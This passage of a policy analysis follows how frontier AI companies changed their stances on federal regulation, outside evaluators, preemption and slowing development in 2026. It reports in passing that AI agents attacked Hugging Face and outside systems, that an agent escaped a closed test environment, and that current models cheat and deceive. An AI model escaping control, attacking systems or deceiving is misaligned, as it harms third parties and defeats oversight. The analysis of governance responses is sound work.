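| Google | Power to block | Opposed SB 1047 (by August) | — | Developers certify their own models (by November) | Little |
| Google | Preemption | — | — | Defers to federal authority on national security (by November) | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Testing and power to block | Opposed SB 1047 (by August) | — | — | Unclear |
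| Microsoft | Preemption | — | — | Criticised the patchwork of current rules (by November) | Unclear |
| Meta | Testing | Opposed SB 1047 (by August) | Took no side on SB 53 (September) | Voluntary accord with outside evaluators (September) | Slightly stricter |
| Meta | Power to block | Opposed SB 1047 (by August) | — | Against review before release (August) | None |
| Meta | Slowing down | — | — | Against (August) | Unclear |
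| xAI | Testing and power to block | Elon Musk said SB 1047 should "probably" pass (August) | — | Voluntary accord with outside evaluators (September) | Unclear |
| xAI | Slowing down | — | — | Musk in favour (September) | Unclear |

Google's plan illustrates the wide difference between testing a model and having the power to stop it. Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to this body that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that Google describes this step as certification, not as giving officials the power to refuse approval.

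Microsoft's record is a reason not to rely on a company's proposals. In a 2023 paper, it suggested that a new regulator license the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. A year later it opposed SB 1047, even though the bill required no licences.

Anthropic changed its position most, and did so before the alarms of the autumn. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had therefore asked for transparency first, so that lawmakers could write precise rules later. He now thought it was time for those rules, because the company's Mythos Preview model had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory outside tests for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological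 weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and government authority to keep a model off the market.

This is at least consistent with Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which also argued that the science was too young for detailed rules.

### The call to slow down

Bloomberg reported on 11 September 2026 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) publicly asked the industry to slow down.

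Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack did little damage, but he thought that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

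He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
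3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about how a dangerous model would behave from the weak models of that time. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. This explains why he did not want a slowdown earlier, but it also gives him no obvious point at which to stop wanting one, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models.

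Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay on the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman said that concentrating on safety would have drawbacks, but that keeping people confident in American developers justified them (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). A few days later he added that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Musk's support is harder to interpret because he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year.

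Mark Zuckerberg had already made the opposite case in *The Future is for Everyone*. Mion (2026), in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, reported on the essay on 10 August, a month before Amodei's. Zuckerberg argued that safety comes from a balance of power, because no company or government can dominate the rest if everyone has superintelligent AI. He distrusted anyone who thought AI so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" could make it safe, and could not see why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he would let the government see partly trained models, but thought the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month".

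Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mainly about whether defence can keep up with attack. If millions of people with good AI can stop one person with the same AI from causing a disaster, spreading AI widely is fairly safe. But a balance of power does not help much against an engineered virus, which was Amodei's example in July's debate over open models. It also does not help much against a model that its own developer cannot control, the danger he stressed in September. Zuckerberg's worry about concentration is still reasonable, because an agreement among a few companies on how fast to advance could also protect them from competitors.

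Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and vaguely mentions possible future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished. Zuckerberg's August essay had not mentioned outside audits, so Meta shifted its position slightly by signing. Both Meta and Anthropic could accept the accord because it did not require anyone to slow down.

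### Anthropic's leaked bill

Two and a half weeks later, on 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating to congressional offices, and campaigners learned what the company had been asking for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the bill's terms.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

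Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

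Outside evaluators would examine each company's models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would have covered the main provisions of California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois, and presumably also the independent evaluations that Anthropic had praised in August, which were still before the Massachusetts legislature.

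### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, had already introduced a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Like Anthropic's draft, it requires outside evaluators and overrides state laws on frontier AI. The critics therefore objected that under Anthropic's draft states would lose their powers in exchange for a weaker federal law, since they could not object to preemption alone.

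Hashim finds two main weaknesses in Anthropic's draft compared with the FRONTIER Act. The Act sets standards for evaluators and requires them to be licensed, whereas the draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also make it much harder to block a model, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make getting a court order against a dangerous model harder than under existing law.

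The draft was also rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Any improvement would need another act of Congress, which is a strange choice for a company that expects AI to change quickly. Hashim does credit the draft with handling companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

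The most damaging comparison may be with Anthropic's own earlier proposals. The company's October draft let private evaluators certify themselves, although in June Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect any such evaluators.

### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. He said the draft turned part of the company's published framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

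He said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and wanted it to be narrow. The draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and the courts' ordinary liability rules. But he conceded that its wording needed work, and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also explained that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass an AI law that put no limits on state or federal regulation.

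He argued that a power as large as blocking needed protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever could. He said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its national security powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the clause barring any other agency from suspending a model, since the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's own models offline in June.

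He said that Anthropic had copied the harm thresholds from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. The numbers do match SB 53, but in California they determine which risks a company has to write about and report, while in the draft they determined which models the government could stop. A threshold that is tolerable for reporting may be much too high for deciding when the government can use an emergency power.

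Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought Cimino had missed the main point, which was that if a mistake could be irreversible, the government should take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He accepted that officials might abuse this power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its essays are, because the company wrote it for legislators who might have passed it and did not expect the public to read it. However, a lobbyist's draft also reflects guesses about what Congress will accept, so Anthropic may have wanted a stronger law and thought it could not pass. If so, it misjudged the politics, since a stronger bill with supporters in both parties already existed.

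### "Part 2" and the training delay

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable.

The new position addressed most of the critics' objections. In passages quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could use "a well-defined administrative process" to block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. On preemption, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be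 free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Under the proposed speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This would give people time to examine each generation of AI before it contributes to the next.

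Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

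Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks companies should stop AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. The group modelled how far each measure would postpone future capabilities:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
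| A 60-to-90-day wait for the leading companies, from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |

These are rough estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first one is slightly too low. It is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. When the run starts in January, it can presumably use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

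Amodei and the forecasters can both be right. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice because it gives up half of that lead, but the world still gains only a few days. For campaigners, the delay therefore matters more as evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices than as a slowdown.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that developers should agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and should have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they favour perplexity as the common measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores.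 A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten.

A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but OpenAI did not say where the limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would have great difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree.

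### Actions that cost something

A company can endorse an essay quickly and lose nothing if it later changes its mind. The same is true of the favourable replies in September, the White House accord and OpenAI's proposed limits. It is also true of the five principles in "Part 2" until Anthropic supports a bill that contains them.

Anthropic's training delay is the clearest sacrifice so far, since no incident forced it and competitors did not have to do the same. The embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic had begun working with by November, are also meaningful because they might find something embarrassing, though they cost little to employ.

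OpenAI's best evidence is its decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". It paused after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, so a cautious company might have had to pause anyway. Altman also said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the postponement does not seem to have left it short of money.

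Little that Google, Meta and xAI have done belongs in this category. They have signed an accord that they could keep without giving up anything of value.

### What makes companies change their positions

Several forces act on these companies at once, and they do not all push towards restraint.

**Market rank.** *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that slows every company equally preserves the leader's advantage, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a leader that slows down alone gives up its advantage, so market rank does not explain Anthropic's training delay. Rank may still affect whether Anthropic keeps supporting equal limits, and that support will be a better test of its sincerity if OpenAI or Google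 takes the lead.

Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once a company lists its shares, its managers answer to more shareholders, who will want growth and predictable rules. Those preferences favour a single federal law over improvised orders or long delays. The warning in the prospectus also makes it harder for Anthropic to tell the public later that the risks are imaginary.

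**Compliance cost** is probably a weak force for companies of this size. Twenty embedded evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is trivial for a company raising $30 billion. Delaying a release costs far more. We should therefore expect companies to accept audits fairly easily and resist anything that can delay a release, and the table mostly shows this.

**State laws.** Every state that passes its own rules gives companies another reason to want a federal law. OpenAI now describes state laws as a bridge to a national standard, and Cimino cited reluctant members of Congress when he defended preemption. This pressure unites rivals more reliably than any other, because none of them wants fifty different audits. It also gives campaigners something to bargain with, since the more states have strong laws, the more a federal law ought to offer in return for overriding them.

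The October draft looks like a response to the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June. It would have required officials to prove their case to a judge who owed them no deference. Hashim thinks the company was trying to protect itself after being the target of a capricious administration. This is understandable, but a rule that prevents arbitrary orders can also block justified ones.

**Safety incidents** seem to have moved companies furthest in the shortest time. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons, and an escape led to OpenAI's pause. Publicity appears to matter as much as the danger. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. The effect may fade if a year passes without another serious incident.

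**Staff.** July's staff statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation both came in the weeks before Amodei's first essay. Amodei believes recruitment also spreads good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's policies attracted them, and says those companies then become interested in the same policies. Mowshowitz notes that candidates may praise a policy partly to fit in. But companies still need the best researchers, so pressure from staff should last until AI can replace them.

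**Conviction.** Amodei's reasons for wanting transparency in 2024 and binding rules in 2026 are consistent, and he has now made some sacrifice for them. The October draft suggests that conviction did not determine what his company's lobbyists wrote. Conviction probably affects what Anthropic does with its own models more than what it asks of Congress, because fear of a hostile government and of fifty state laws also influences those requests.

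Incidents and staff push companies mainly towards restraint, while stock market listings, state laws and federal coercion push them mainly towards a predictable national rule. The second group of pressures is steadier, because Congress will remain slow and investors will keep wanting certainty, whereas the shock of July could wear off.

### Two ways the split could end

The split between AI companies could end if campaigners persuaded them to agree on real restraint. The companies would then support a federal law that requires licensed evaluators to test every frontier model, lets officials stop a dangerous one in time, and imposes a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI. States could still set stricter rules.

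The companies could also agree on a weak federal law that bars stronger state ones. It might write the White House accord into statute, with audits of whatever procedures each company had chosen, and override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each company would gain something. Anthropic would be safer from sudden orders, OpenAI would get a single standard, Google would avoid a government veto over releases, and Meta could go on publishing models. This would superficially resemble the better outcome, since the companies would jointly support an AI safety law.

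If Congress acted soon, it would be more likely to pass the weak law. That law requires less trust between rivals, and the October draft shows that even Anthropic, the company most in favour of regulation, was prepared to offer something close to it. But Anthropic retreated within days when campaigners objected, and by late November Amodei was asking for much more. Campaigners can evidently still influence the terms, but they were able to this time because the draft leaked, and the next one may not.

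The disagreement over slowing down will probably last longest. Zuckerberg objects to slowing down because of how he thinks AI becomes safe, and because his business depends on spreading AI widely. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other than they were in August, but have not agreed on a number, a regulator or a penalty.

The text of Anthropic's revised bill will be the best early evidence of whether the divisions will last. Campaigners should look at whether the government licenses the evaluators, how much courts must defer to them, and which state laws survive. They should also ask whether Anthropic and OpenAI would support a bill that preempts no state laws. A company that wants restraint should accept such a bill even if it would prefer a single national rule, but a company that mainly wants relief from state laws has no reason to.

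An earlier test will come in Massachusetts, where the legislative session ends on 5 January 2027. OpenAI could drop its opposition to independent evaluations, which would fit its call for proof of safeguards at each threshold. If it keeps lobbying against the evaluations, its November proposal was probably about limits it does not expect to face soon.

What companies do with their own models in the new year will also be informative. A 14-day wait is easy to keep when no rival is about to release something better, and Anthropic has called it only an experiment. Anthropic's next training run is due to begin in January. The delay will have been a safety measure if the embedded evaluators publicly confirm that Anthropic has met the higher standard it set itself, or if Anthropic waits longer because it has not. It will have been just a postponement if the run starts on time and nobody outside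 the company can tell what improved.
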